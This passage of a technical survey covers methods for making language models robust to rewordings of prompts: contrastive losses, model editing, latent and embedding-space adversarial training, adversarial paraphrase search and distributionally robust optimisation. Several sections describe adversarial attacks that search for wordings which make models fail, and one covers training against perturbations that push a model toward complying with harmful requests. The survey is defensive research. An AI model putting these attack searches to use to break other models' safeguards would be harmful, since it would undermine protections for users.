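At $\tau=0.5$, the scores are 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, and the loss is about 0.91. The table also gives the size of the gradient with respect to each similarity.

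| | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Pull towards the positive | 2.66 | 1.20 |
| Push from the negative at 0.7 | 2.35 | 0.66 |
| Push from the negative at 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

A low temperature makes the contrastive loss concentrate on pushing away the most similar negative. At a temperature of 0.05, which Yan and colleagues used, a negative with similarity 0.7 is pushed more than seven times as hard as one with similarity 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, it is pushed only about 1.2 times as hard.

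The same arithmetic shows why the model learns little from negatives taken from other tasks. If both negatives had a similarity of 0.2, the loss at $\tau=0.05$ would be about 0.00001, and the pull towards the positive would be more than 10,000 times weaker than in the table. The model can also no longer get a low loss by giving every request the same vector, because all the similarities would then be 1, and with two negatives the loss would be $\ln3$, or 1.10, at any temperature.

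CoIN adds this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy, with a weight that changes during training. The printed formula sets the weight to the *larger* of a constant $\lambda$ and the ratio of cross-entropy to contrastive loss. However, Yan and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as an upper bound on the weight, which calls for the *smaller* of the two:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\min\!\left(\lambda,\;\mathrm{sg}\!\left[\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}}{\mathcal L_{\text{ctr}}}\right]\right)\mathcal L_{\text{ctr}},$$

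where sg again marks the stopped gradient. Suppose cross-entropy is 0.5, the contrastive loss is 0.14 and $\lambda$ is 1,000, the value they chose. With the minimum, the weight is about 3.5 and the two terms contribute equally. With the maximum, the weight is 1,000, and the contrastive term is nearly 300 times as large as cross-entropy. The minimum fits their stated aim of scaling the contrastive loss to the size of the cross-entropy, and Sadrieh also capped the weighted term at the cross-entropy. In this version, $\lambda$ matters only after the contrastive loss has fallen below a thousandth of the cross-entropy.

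### Results on familiar tasks

Yan and colleagues started from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. They trained one copy with CoIN and another with cross-entropy alone, using the same data, with the same wordings, for the same number of steps.

The evaluation used up to 300 examples from each of ten datasets in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Each dataset had six new instructions in each of five conditions: unaltered, with typing errors, with words replaced by similar ones, with a random ten-character string at the end, and paraphrased. The table gives average accuracy.

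| Change to the instruction | Alpaca | Cross-entropy only | CoIN | Gain from the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.0% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 1.9 |
| Typing errors | 46.3% | 65.6% | 69.4% | 3.8 |
| Similar words | 45.0% | 63.1% | 67.5% | 4.4 |
| Random string | 50.4% | 65.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 |
| Paraphrase | 52.7% | 67.9% | 69.4% | 1.5 |

The paper reports an average gain of 2.5 points, but the gains in its detailed results average 2.9. Either way, most of the improvement over Alpaca came from the extra fine-tuning, which raised accuracy by 15 to 19 points without the contrastive loss.

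CoIN's gain was smallest on paraphrases, even though rewritten instructions were the only kind of variation in its training data. The cross-entropy model had little room to improve on paraphrases, since it scored only 1.3 points lower on them than on unaltered instructions. For CoIN, the gap was 1.7 points. With typing errors, the gap shrank from 3.6 points for the cross-entropy model to 1.7 for CoIN, and with similar words it shrank from 6.1 to 3.6. So the contrastive loss made the model more robust to noise, but it didn't improve scores on paraphrases any more than on unaltered instructions.

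The gains were also uneven across tasks. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points in judging grammar and 5.4 in deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, but by only 1.7 in natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and 1.4 in sentiment analysis. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy with typing errors rose from 52.1% to 72.4%. That increase accounts for more than half of the average gain for typing errors.

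Yan and colleagues suggest that grammar and sentence comparison benefit most because the loss separates inputs with different meanings. If so, part of the gain comes from the model getting better at these tasks rather than becoming more tolerant of wording. But the standard deviation across instructions also fell most on these tasks, from 9.2 to 3.9 points for grammar and from 11.0 to 5.9 for sentence comparison, compared with 3.7 to 3.5 for inference.

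They also varied $\lambda$. The table shows accuracy in the three noisy conditions.

| λ | Typing errors | Similar words | Random string |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contrastive loss | 65.6% | 63.1% | 65.8% |
| 1 | 65.2% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 10 | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| 100 | 68.6% | 65.9% | 68.8% |
| 1,000 | 69.4% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| 10,000 | 68.5% | 67.4% | 69.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 65.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% |

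These results are further evidence that the formula uses a minimum. With a maximum, the contrastive term would never be smaller than cross-entropy, so $\lambda=1$ should have had a clear effect. A weight of at least 100 million should also have far outweighed cross-entropy and made the answers much worse, yet accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained without the contrastive loss. Yan and colleagues chose $\lambda=1{,}000$ using these same test results, which makes their main result slightly optimistic, although 100 and 10,000 did almost as well.

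All the tasks in the test also appeared in training, and only the instructions were new. Yan and colleagues chose this design to separate robustness to wording from the ability to do new tasks. Their result therefore does not cover unfamiliar tasks, on which Sadrieh and Štefánik later tested the method. The experiment also doesn't show how much the negatives contributed, because Yan and colleagues didn't train a model to match the positives alone.

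### Agents that learn from one format

Aissi and colleagues applied a contrastive loss to reinforcement learning. Their agents were small language models that read a description of a situation, chose an action and received a reward for reaching a goal. The researchers trained them with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and wrote each situation in four formats: two lists with the sections in different orders, a version with XML-like tags, and ordinary prose. These formats differ more than most paraphrases do. When an agent trained on a single list format had to read prose, its success rate in the household game fell by more than 30 percentage points.

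Their loss compares squared distances. If $z$ is the vector for a situation in one format, $z^+$ the same situation in another format and $z^-$ a different situation in the original format, the model pays

$$\max\left(0,\;\|z-z^+\|^2-\|z-z^-\|^2+1\right).$$

The loss is zero once the squared distance to the different situation is at least 1 greater than the squared distance to the matching one. As in CoIN, the negative shares the original's phrasing but differs in content.

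The contrastive agents were trained with rewards in one format and with only the contrastive loss in the other three, while the comparison agents were trained with rewards in all four. The table gives cosine similarities in the household game, and success with a fifth format that neither group was trained on.

| Model and training | Different situations, same format | Same situation, different formats | Success with a new format |
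| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-78M, rewards in four formats | 0.991 | 0.371 | 77% |
| Flan-T5-78M, contrastive | 0.907 | 0.806 | 92% |
| Flan-T5-780M, rewards in four formats | 0.998 | 0.470 | 80% |
| Flan-T5-780M, contrastive | 0.939 | 0.812 | 86% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, rewards in four formats | 0.997 | 0.501 | 66% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, contrastive | 0.994 | 0.940 | 76% |

Training on four formats left the vectors grouped by format. The contrastive loss brought the formats much closer together and raised success by 6 to 15 points, but in all three models, the vectors for different situations in one format were still more similar on average than those for the same situation in two formats. The agent can apparently handle a new format even if its vectors aren't grouped mainly by content.

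The contrastive agents also answered questions about the game more accurately. They counted the objects in a place correctly 52% of the time, compared with 25% for agents rewarded in all four formats. Results were less consistent in BabyAI-Text, a game of moving around a grid, where the contrastive version of Flan-T5-780M scored about 3 points lower on average than the comparison agent and GPT-Neo did poorly with the prose format.

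The agents also differed in where they received rewards, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of adding the contrastive loss. Concentrating the rewards on one format may have made the game easier to learn, and the contrastive loss may then have transferred the skill to other formats. That would be useful because reinforcement learning in every format takes a lot of compute.

### Matching without negatives

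*Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CREME, a method that changes a single matrix in a code-writing model. CREME's loss has no negatives, so it shows what matching can do without them, although Sadrieh lists it among the contrastive methods.

One of their examples is a request to CodeLlama-7B for a function that returns $2^n$ modulo $p$. The model wrote a correct program, but when the prompt misspelled "modulo" and "numerics", it returned $2n$ modulo $p$. CREME uses one such pair of prompts, in two steps:

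1. Find the sensitive layer. For each layer in turn, replace the hidden states for the altered prompt with those for the original, let the later layers finish the computation and run the resulting program on test cases. The best layer is the one where this swap recovers the largest share of the lost accuracy.
2. Edit that layer. Train only the output matrix of its feed-forward block to lower

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(h_{\text{altered}},\,h_{\text{original}}\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(h_{\text{original}}^{\text{new}},\,h_{\text{original}}\big),$$

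where MSE is the mean squared distance between hidden states, and $h_{\text{original}}$ is the state for the original prompt before the edit.

The right-hand term keeps the model from treating the original prompt differently. Neither term involves a different request, so a layer that produced these same states for every prompt would also have a loss of zero. The edit did not cause this collapse. On two sets of programming problems, it raised the share of altered prompts that led to a correct program by a relative 63%, while accuracy on unaltered prompts changed by no more than one point. Starting from the existing states and changing only one matrix probably helped prevent the collapse.

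The sensitive layers were mostly in the middle and later parts of the network, though their position varied by model. In the X-ray model described earlier, training the early layers worked best, so there is no general rule about which layers to change.

CREME is less useful for paraphrases than for small errors. It handles one kind of alteration at a time, and it compares the original and altered prompts token by token, aligned at their ends. Most tokens still line up after a misspelling, but usually not after a free paraphrase.

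### Contrasting answers instead of hidden states

A more recent method, CoIPO, applies the contrastive idea to answer distributions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, take a clean prompt, a noisy version of it and a clean prompt from another task. They append the same correct answer to all three and compare the model's predictions for each token of that answer:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^{\text{noisy}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{clean}}\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^{\text{noisy}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{other}}\big)\Big].$$

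The left-hand term is a consistency loss between the noisy and clean prompts. The subtracted term rewards the model for making different predictions after the other task's prompt.

CoIPO thus uses the kind of negative that contributed little to CoIN's training. One likely reason such negatives can still have an effect is that KL divergence has no upper limit, so the reward for separation can keep growing. CoIN's loss, by contrast, flattens out once the negatives are far away. But with an unlimited reward, training can keep lowering the loss without bringing the noisy and clean prompts any closer.

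Yang and colleagues trained on 25 FLAN datasets with random noise in the prompts. They tested on five GLUE datasets with clean prompts and four kinds of noise, none of which was a full paraphrase. The table gives average accuracy over all five prompt conditions.

| Model | No training | Cross-entropy on noisy prompts | CoIN | CoIPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7B) | 46.6% | 54.7% | 58.6% | 63.9% |
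| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.2% | 76.9% | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.5% | 79.8% | 71.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.4% | 84.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% |

CoIPO had the highest average for every model, but its lead over cross-entropy shrank to one point at 72 billion parameters. For Alpaca, the lead mostly reflects better performance on clean prompts, where CoIPO scored 67.0% and cross-entropy 57.3%. Noise lowered CoIPO's score by an average of 3.9 points and cross-entropy's by 3.2. On Qwen2.5-7B, CoIPO did reduce the drop, from 1.4 points to 0.5.

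CoIN beat cross-entropy by about four points on both 7B models, which supports the original finding by Yan and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, it fell eight points behind cross-entropy and was worse than no training, and on the 72B model it was two points behind. Yang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The temperature and $\lambda$ that Yan and colleagues chose for Alpaca may suit larger models poorly, but testing this would require retuning both for each model.

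## Can gradients stand in for the worst wording?

Nearly all the methods described so far train on wordings that exist before training begins. Adversarial training instead searches, during training, for the input that the current model handles worst. If $\mathcal P(x)$ is the set of all wordings equivalent to the request $x$, the ideal objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal P(x)}\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(x',y).$$

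The inner step finds the worst wording for the current weights, and the outer step changes the weights to reduce the loss on it. Training alternates between the two because a different wording may become the worst as the model learns. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the five wordings give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If "yes" is correct, ordinary training on all five wordings lowers their average loss, currently 0.84, while the min-max objective uses only the last wording, whose loss is 2.30.

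The inner step is easy for images because a program can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and the picture still shows the same thing. Words have no in-between values. The gradient at a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input, usually points to a place where there is no other word. A search over real text therefore has to try substitutions, and twenty words with ten candidates each allow $10^{20}$ combinations, many of which change the meaning or make no sense.

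Gradients can still suggest which substitutions to try. HotFlip, an attack from 2018, estimates the effect of replacing a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$ as

$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx(e'-e)^\top\nabla_e\mathcal L,$$

so one backward pass ranks every possible swap. But the formula takes no account of meaning and could recommend replacing "always" with "never". It is also rough for distant tokens, so an attacker has to run the model on the best candidates to check them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked models that score texts, such as search rankers, with up to 512 rounds of edits and 256 candidates per round. That is up to 131,000 candidates for a single text, and with smaller budgets the models looked misleadingly robust.

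### From words to vectors

A common way to avoid this search is to add a vector $\delta$ of limited length to the word embeddings $e(x)$, instead of changing the words:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}\big(e(x)+\delta,\,y\big).$$

We can compute such a *latent perturbation* directly from the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the embeddings. If the loss is roughly linear over such a short distance, the most harmful choice is $\delta=\epsilon g/\|g\|$, which raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|$. Projected gradient descent refines this by taking several small steps that increase the loss, shrinking $\delta$ back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it gets longer.

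Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced virtual adversarial training in 2015 and soon applied it to text classifiers. The method chooses the perturbation $\delta$ to maximise the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it, so it needs no correct answers. At $\delta=0$ the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the search has to start from a small random vector.

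FreeLB, from 2019, takes several gradient steps for each example. Every backward pass yields the gradient for the perturbation and, with little extra computation, the gradient for the weights. FreeLB averages the weight gradients over all the steps instead of using only the last. Tamber and colleagues cite it as an example of how perturbing embeddings can improve performance on ordinary inputs as well as robustness.

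SMART, from the same period, combines the two ideas. Its main objective is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\delta)+\mathrm{KL}(p_\delta\,\|\,p)\Big],$$

where $p$ and $p_\delta$ are the model's output distributions without and with the perturbation. The added smoothness term is a symmetric consistency loss in which a perturbed input takes the place of the second wording. SMART also discourages each update from changing the model's outputs too much.

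All these methods make a model's output change slowly around each training input. They help with paraphrases only if paraphrases lie near those inputs or expose the same weaknesses as nearby points do. Robustness to embedding changes does not always carry over to changes in text. Tamber and colleagues trained scoring models against one-step embedding perturbations and found that this protected them poorly against an attacker who inserts unrelated sentences. They did not test paraphrases as an attack.

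### Perturbing hidden states

*Latent adversarial training* adds the vector to the hidden states inside the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a part $f_\theta$ that turns text into hidden states and a part $g_\theta$ that turns hidden states into an output. With an additive perturbation, the general objective is

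$$\min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

This form is untargeted because $\delta_i$ can cause any departure from the desired answer $y_i$. In the targeted form, $\delta_i$ minimises the loss on a particular bad answer, such as compliance with a harmful request. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that hidden states represent features more abstractly than inputs do, which would make it easier for training to reach the source of a behaviour. They perturbed hidden states only at the prompt's tokens, and usually got better results from four evenly spaced layers than from one. To keep training stable, they mixed in ordinary chat data or penalised drift from the original model.

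Their method took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, and R2D2, a defence that searches for adversarial strings of real tokens, took more than 6,500 times as much.

Whether the perturbation preserves meaning matters little for harmful requests, which the model should refuse however strongly the vector steers it toward complying, but it matters a great deal for paraphrases. If the vector effectively turns "What is the capital of France?" into a question about Spain, training the model to answer "Paris" teaches it to ignore a real difference. Limiting the length of $\delta$ doesn't reliably prevent this, because a short vector can change the meaning and two faithful wordings can lie far apart.

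### How far the first-order argument reaches

The case for perturbing hidden states draws on a first-order approximation of the model's sensitivity to rewording. Liu and Chu derive an approximate bound in which a rewording changes the log probability of the correct answer by at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states of the two wordings. Contrastive methods try to reduce that distance, while adversarial training mainly reduces the gradient, because the harm from the worst small perturbation is proportional to the gradient's length.

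Liu and Chu tested the account on 11 models from four series. Within each series, models with a larger average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, the share of template pairs in which one template gets a question right and the other gets it wrong. In a more direct test, they replaced the hidden state for one wording with the state for another and ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct option differed between wordings by 2.49 on average before the swap. Swapping a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, swapping halfway through reduced it to 1.06, and swapping at three quarters reduced it to 0.73.

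Some of the difference remained after the swap. If the swap had covered every token, the later layers would have computed identical outputs. It presumably covered only the final token, so the later layers could still use the states of the earlier tokens, which differed between the two wordings. The distance between two vectors at one layer therefore leaves out part of what a rewording changes.

The linear approximation also gets less accurate with distance, as Liu and Chu acknowledge. Its error grows roughly with the square of the distance, which reached about 70 in the late layers of Llama-3.2-3B. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.9, and a rewording lowers that answer's score, relative to the other's, by 5. The gradient at the starting point is 0.1, so the formula puts the drop in log probability at no more than 0.5. The true drop is 2.76, well above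 that bound, because the gradient steepens as the model loses confidence.

Gradient-chosen vectors also differ from paraphrases in direction. A gradient-chosen vector points in the direction that does the most harm, while a paraphrase can move the hidden state in any direction. In the 3,072-dimensional hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, a random vector of length 70 has, on average, about the same first-order effect as a gradient-chosen vector of length 1. Paraphrases do not move hidden states at random, but much of the movement may have little effect on the answer. A short adversarial vector can therefore do as much harm as a real paraphrase without resembling one.

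### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

Fu and Barez adapted latent adversarial training to paraphrases in a method called Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP). They first examined how the paraphrases in RobustAlpacaEval move the hidden states of Llama-2-13b-chat. They graded the answers with a reward model and measured the distances between the last token's hidden states after layer 20 of 40. On average, the worst paraphrase of a query was farther from the original than two paraphrases were from each other. The farther it was from the original, the more answer quality tended to fall, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

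This is modest support for using distance as a guide to harm. A correlation of 0.36 means that distance accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranks. The comparison of average distances is also uneven, because one is measured from the original to a paraphrase and the other between two paraphrases. GPT-4 drafted all the paraphrases, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble the original, regardless of which is worst. A fairer comparison would measure the distance from the original to the worst paraphrase and to each of the others.

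LAP looks for a long vector that barely changes the loss, and treats it as a "continuous paraphrase":

$$\max_\delta\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad|J_\delta-J_0|\le\epsilon,$$

where $J_0$ is the cross-entropy on the desired answer without the perturbation and $J_\delta$ is the cross-entropy with it. Some training examples get ordinary fine-tuning. For the others, the program works as follows:

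1. Add a vector $\delta$ to the hidden states after one chosen layer and compute $J_\delta$.
2. Keeping the model's weights fixed, change $\delta$ by a gradient step that lowers $-\|\delta\|+\lambda\big(|J_\delta-J_0|-\epsilon\big)$. The left-hand term lengthens the vector, and the right-hand term resists changes in the loss.
3. Update the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the strength of that resistance, by $\log\lambda\leftarrow\log\lambda+\alpha\lambda(J_\delta-J_0-\epsilon)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier grows when the loss has risen by more than $\epsilon$ and shrinks otherwise. Working with its logarithm keeps it positive.
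4. After several rounds of these steps, fix $\delta$ and train the model's weights to lower $J_\delta$.

LAP's inner loop therefore maximises the length of the vector while limiting the change in loss. This is the reverse of latent adversarial training, which takes the usual adversarial approach of maximising the loss within a limit on the vector's length.

Fu and Barez used LoRA to fine-tune three models on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot responses. They tested the models on RobustAlpacaEval, using GPT-4o-mini to compare each answer with one from GPT-4. The table gives the win rate with the worst wording of each query, then the average over wordings.

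| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B (40 queries) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 1.44% / 15.39% | 0.01% / 12.62% | 0.04% / 13.24% |
| With 10,000 added paraphrases | 1.77% / 13.75% | 1.64% / 12.38% | 2.50% / 13.34% |
| Swarm distillation on those paraphrases | 3.09% / 11.64% | 1.00% / 10.50% | 1.36% / 12.99% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.04% / 14.98% | 1.38% / 12.06% | 2.50% / 13.81% |
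| LAP | 1.99% / 15.48% | 1.59% / 14.05% | 4.01% / 14.08% |

LAP raised the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 points over plain fine-tuning, the paper's headline result. It had the highest worst-case win rate among the training methods on only one of the three models. On Mistral-7B, adding paraphrases to the data did slightly better. LAP had the highest average among the training methods on all three models, though its lead over plain fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B was only 0.09 points.

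These differences are too small to support a ranking. With 40 queries, one certain win adds 2.5 points, so LAP's lead on Llama-2-13B amounts to about 0.6 of a win. On Llama-3-8B, the paper reports two worst-case scores for LAP, 1.99% in the main comparison and 4.98% in the ablation study, without explaining the discrepancy. That 3-point difference is more than five times LAP's gain over fine-tuning on that model. Fu and Barez sampled answers at a temperature of 1, so scores should vary somewhat between runs, and a minimum over ten sampled answers is especially unstable.

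In the ablation study on Llama-3-8B, removing ordinary fine-tuning lowered the worst-case score from 4.98% to 0.30% and the average from 17.94% to 11.42%, so that part clearly matters. Removing the limit on the loss lowered the worst-case score to 1.56%, but this 3.4-point drop is weak evidence for the limit because it is so close to the unexplained 3-point difference. Using every example for both kinds of training lowered the worst-case score only slightly, to 4.67%.

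LAP also did not reliably narrow the gap between the best and worst wordings. Compared with fine-tuning, it narrowed the gap from 43.6 to 40.3 points on Mistral-7B and from 37.0 to 33.1 on Llama-2-13B, but widened it from 45.8 to 47.8 on Llama-3-8B. Fu and Barez also trained Llama-3-8B further on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). The version that started from LAP then averaged 31.5%, compared with 24.6% for the one that started from ordinary fine-tuning. But its worst-case score was only 0.3 points higher, and its gap was 66 points instead of 56. The higher average therefore looks more like a general improvement in quality than a reduction in paraphrase sensitivity.

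There is little independent evidence on LAP. Sadrieh compared methods from what he calls the three established classes of training-time defence: data construction, consistency regularisation and contrastive alignment. These classes do not include adversarial perturbation.

### Is a harmless vector a paraphrase?

LAP assumes that a perturbation which barely changes the loss has preserved the meaning. Fu and Barez argue that faithful paraphrases generally do not raise the loss by much. That may be true of typical paraphrases, but the method is meant to protect against the ones that most harm the answer. A wording that lowers the probability of a one-word answer from 0.9 to 0.1 raises its loss by 2.2. The paper's plots of the inner loop use limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, all of which would rule out such a wording.

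When the loss is averaged over tokens, as it usually is, longer answers allow a larger total rise in loss. A limit of 0.05 on a 200-token answer allows a total rise of 10, and the perturbation could concentrate that rise on a few decisive tokens. Nothing in the inner loop encourages this, because the loop rewards longer perturbations and penalises changes in the loss.

The assumption also fails in the other direction, because the meaning can change without raising the loss. "Paris" is a good answer to both "Name a European capital" and "Name a large French city", so a vector that turned one request into the other could leave the loss on "Paris" almost unchanged. LAP checks the perturbation against a single answer, which is not enough to show that the meaning is preserved.

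LAP's vectors may also be too short to represent real paraphrases. In Llama-2-13b-chat, the distances between the hidden states of real wordings ranged from roughly 10 to 35. The perturbations that LAP trained in Llama-3-8B stayed below about 0.35 in length after eight steps, and changing the limit on the loss hardly affected them. The comparison is rough because hidden states differ in scale between models, but scale alone seems unlikely to explain a difference of 30 to 100 times. LAP is motivated by the idea that bad paraphrases lie far from the original, yet its vectors appear to stay close to it.

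Fu and Barez do not report translating the perturbed states back into text or comparing them with the states of real paraphrases. The perturbed states might fail such a check, since *REALISTA* (2026) reports that continuous attacks on a model's latent space often decode into prompts that are no longer valid rephrasings. Any benefit from LAP more likely comes from making the model less sensitive to small disturbances in general, as FreeLB and SMART do. A control with random vectors of the same length would help show whether the inner loop contributes anything beyond that.

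*REALISTA* keeps a continuous search closer to real language. For each prompt, it builds a dictionary of directions in latent space, each corresponding to a faithful rephrasing, and then optimises a continuous combination of them. Its attacks succeeded against large reasoning models that answered in free form, where earlier realistic attacks had failed. *REALISTA* does not train a more robust model. An inner loop restricted to such directions would more plausibly be searching among paraphrases, but it would need real rephrasings to build the dictionary, whereas LAP's main advantage is that it needs none.

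### Searching among real paraphrases

The direct alternative to gradients is to generate many paraphrases, check that they preserve the original meaning and keep the ones that cause failures. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does this to make one model fail while a set of reference models keep their answers. It scores sampled paraphrases on both criteria, trains a paraphrasing model on the best ones and can repeat the cycle with new samples. If a paraphrase can make only one model fail, a fixed collection of hard paraphrases may be much less useful for training a different model. The same would apply to a single model whose weaknesses shift during training, which is why the ideal objective requires repeating the search.

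Some methods search for difficult paraphrases without training the model. *Beyond Magic Words* alternates between finding paraphrases that stress a prompt and revising the prompt to withstand them. MixAT, from 2025, does train the model, using both paraphrased adversarial examples and gradient-based perturbations. Tamber and colleagues describe the two techniques as complementary in MixAT's results, but add that combining them often made the model less effective on ordinary tasks.

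Hallucination-R1, the paraphrase generator from Yu and colleagues, comes closest to training on the worst wording found. They trained it in two stages with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used earlier for agreement rewards. In the first stage, a paraphrase earned a reward for preserving the meaning and for differing from the other candidates. In the second, it also had to make Qwen2.5-3B give a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly in its original form. A paraphrase earned nothing if it changed the meaning or the model still answered correctly, and it earned more if it caused a more serious error.

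The search found harder paraphrases, including for models not used in training. On TruthfulQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, a paraphrase from the untrained generator both kept the meaning and caused an error 34% of the time, compared with 39% after the first training stage and 55% after the second. Much of this increase came from the generator producing more faithful paraphrases, since only those could count as failures. Dividing each rate by the share of faithful paraphrases gives about 53% for the untrained generator and 63% for the final one. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives 47% and 52%.

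In the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on this generator's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions. They tested it on paraphrases written by Qwen3-8B itself and by three other generators. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly in every paraphrase, before and after fine-tuning.

| Source of the test paraphrases | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
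| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% → 16.9% | 3.8% → 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 6.1% → 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 7.9% → 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 9.2% → 12.9% |

The gains were about as large on paraphrases from other generators as on Hallucination-R1's own, so the model did not just learn one generator's style. But this was a single round of training with paraphrases chosen to defeat a different, smaller model, which falls short of a min-max loop. The main comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on ordinary paraphrases, so readers cannot tell how much the adversarial search added.

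Training a paraphraser to provoke errors may not have added much on SimpleQuestions. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 6.1% on Hallucination-R1's paraphrases and 5.7% on those from DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. Part of the reason may be that more of DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases pass the check on meaning, which gives Qwen3-8B more chances to fail each question. On PopQA, Hallucination-R1's paraphrases were harder. A developer with access to a strong general-purpose model could probably get many of the difficult wordings by asking it for varied paraphrases and filtering them.

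## How is distributionally robust optimisation applied to wording?

A developer who already has several paraphrases of each question can train hardest on the ones the model handles worst, without searching for new ones. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the general theory behind this kind of reweighting. It replaces the average loss with

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(x,y),$$

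where $\mathcal U$ is the *ambiguity set*, a collection of data distributions that the model might meet after training. Ordinary training is the special case where $\mathcal U$ contains only the training distribution. If the distribution of real requests lies in the set, the model's average loss on them can't exceed the inner maximum.

Adversarial training alters each input separately, whereas most DRO methods reweight the inputs without changing them. The two coincide when the set of allowed distributions includes every mixture of wordings for each question. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the wording with the highest loss, which gives the min-max objective over real paraphrases. A smaller set forces the weight to spread over more wordings.

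### Five wordings, five losses

Suppose a model has losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2 on five wordings of one question. The table shows the loss that training would minimise under each of five rules, and the weight each rule gives to each wording.

| Rule | Loss to minimise | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.60 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
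| Move up to 20% of the weight | 0.80 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Exponential weights, temperature 0.5 | 0.90 | 6.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% | 26.8% | 48.7% |
| Average of the worst 40% | 1.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Maximum | 1.20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The same weights apply to the gradients. Cross-entropy already produces larger gradients for the failing wordings. For a one-token answer, the worst wording here has a gradient 3.9 times as large as the best one under plain averaging. Exponential weights raise that ratio to about 28. Training on the maximum loss uses only one of the five gradients, and the wording it comes from can change from one step to the next when two losses are close.

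### Ways to define the set

Group DRO divides the training data into known groups and minimises the worst average loss over all mixtures of them, which is the loss of the worst single group. In *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), each language pair is a group. For wording, the natural group is a template. After each batch, the training program would multiply template $k$'s weight by $e^{\eta L_k}$, where $L_k$ is the template's average loss and $\eta$ is a step size, then rescale the weights to sum to one.

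Grouping by template hides failures that depend on the question. Suppose template A has a loss of 0.1 on one question and 1.1 on another, while template B has the reverse. Both average 0.6, so group DRO keeps their weights equal even though each question has a wording that fails. This is realistic because Sadrieh found that a single template is rarely the worst for every example. Free paraphrases don't form natural groups, because the third paraphrase of one question is unrelated to the third paraphrase of another. A developer would have to weight the paraphrases separately within each question or group them by style.

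*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does not require groups. At level $\alpha$, it is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, as in the table's 40% row. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) expresses it as a cap on the weights, so that with $m$ examples, none can have a weight above $1/(\alpha m)$. For five wordings and $\alpha=0.4$, the cap is one half. CVaR can also protect unlabelled groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that the worst loss over all subpopulations of size $\alpha$ is an upper bound on the worst group's loss if $\alpha$ is about the size of the smallest group.

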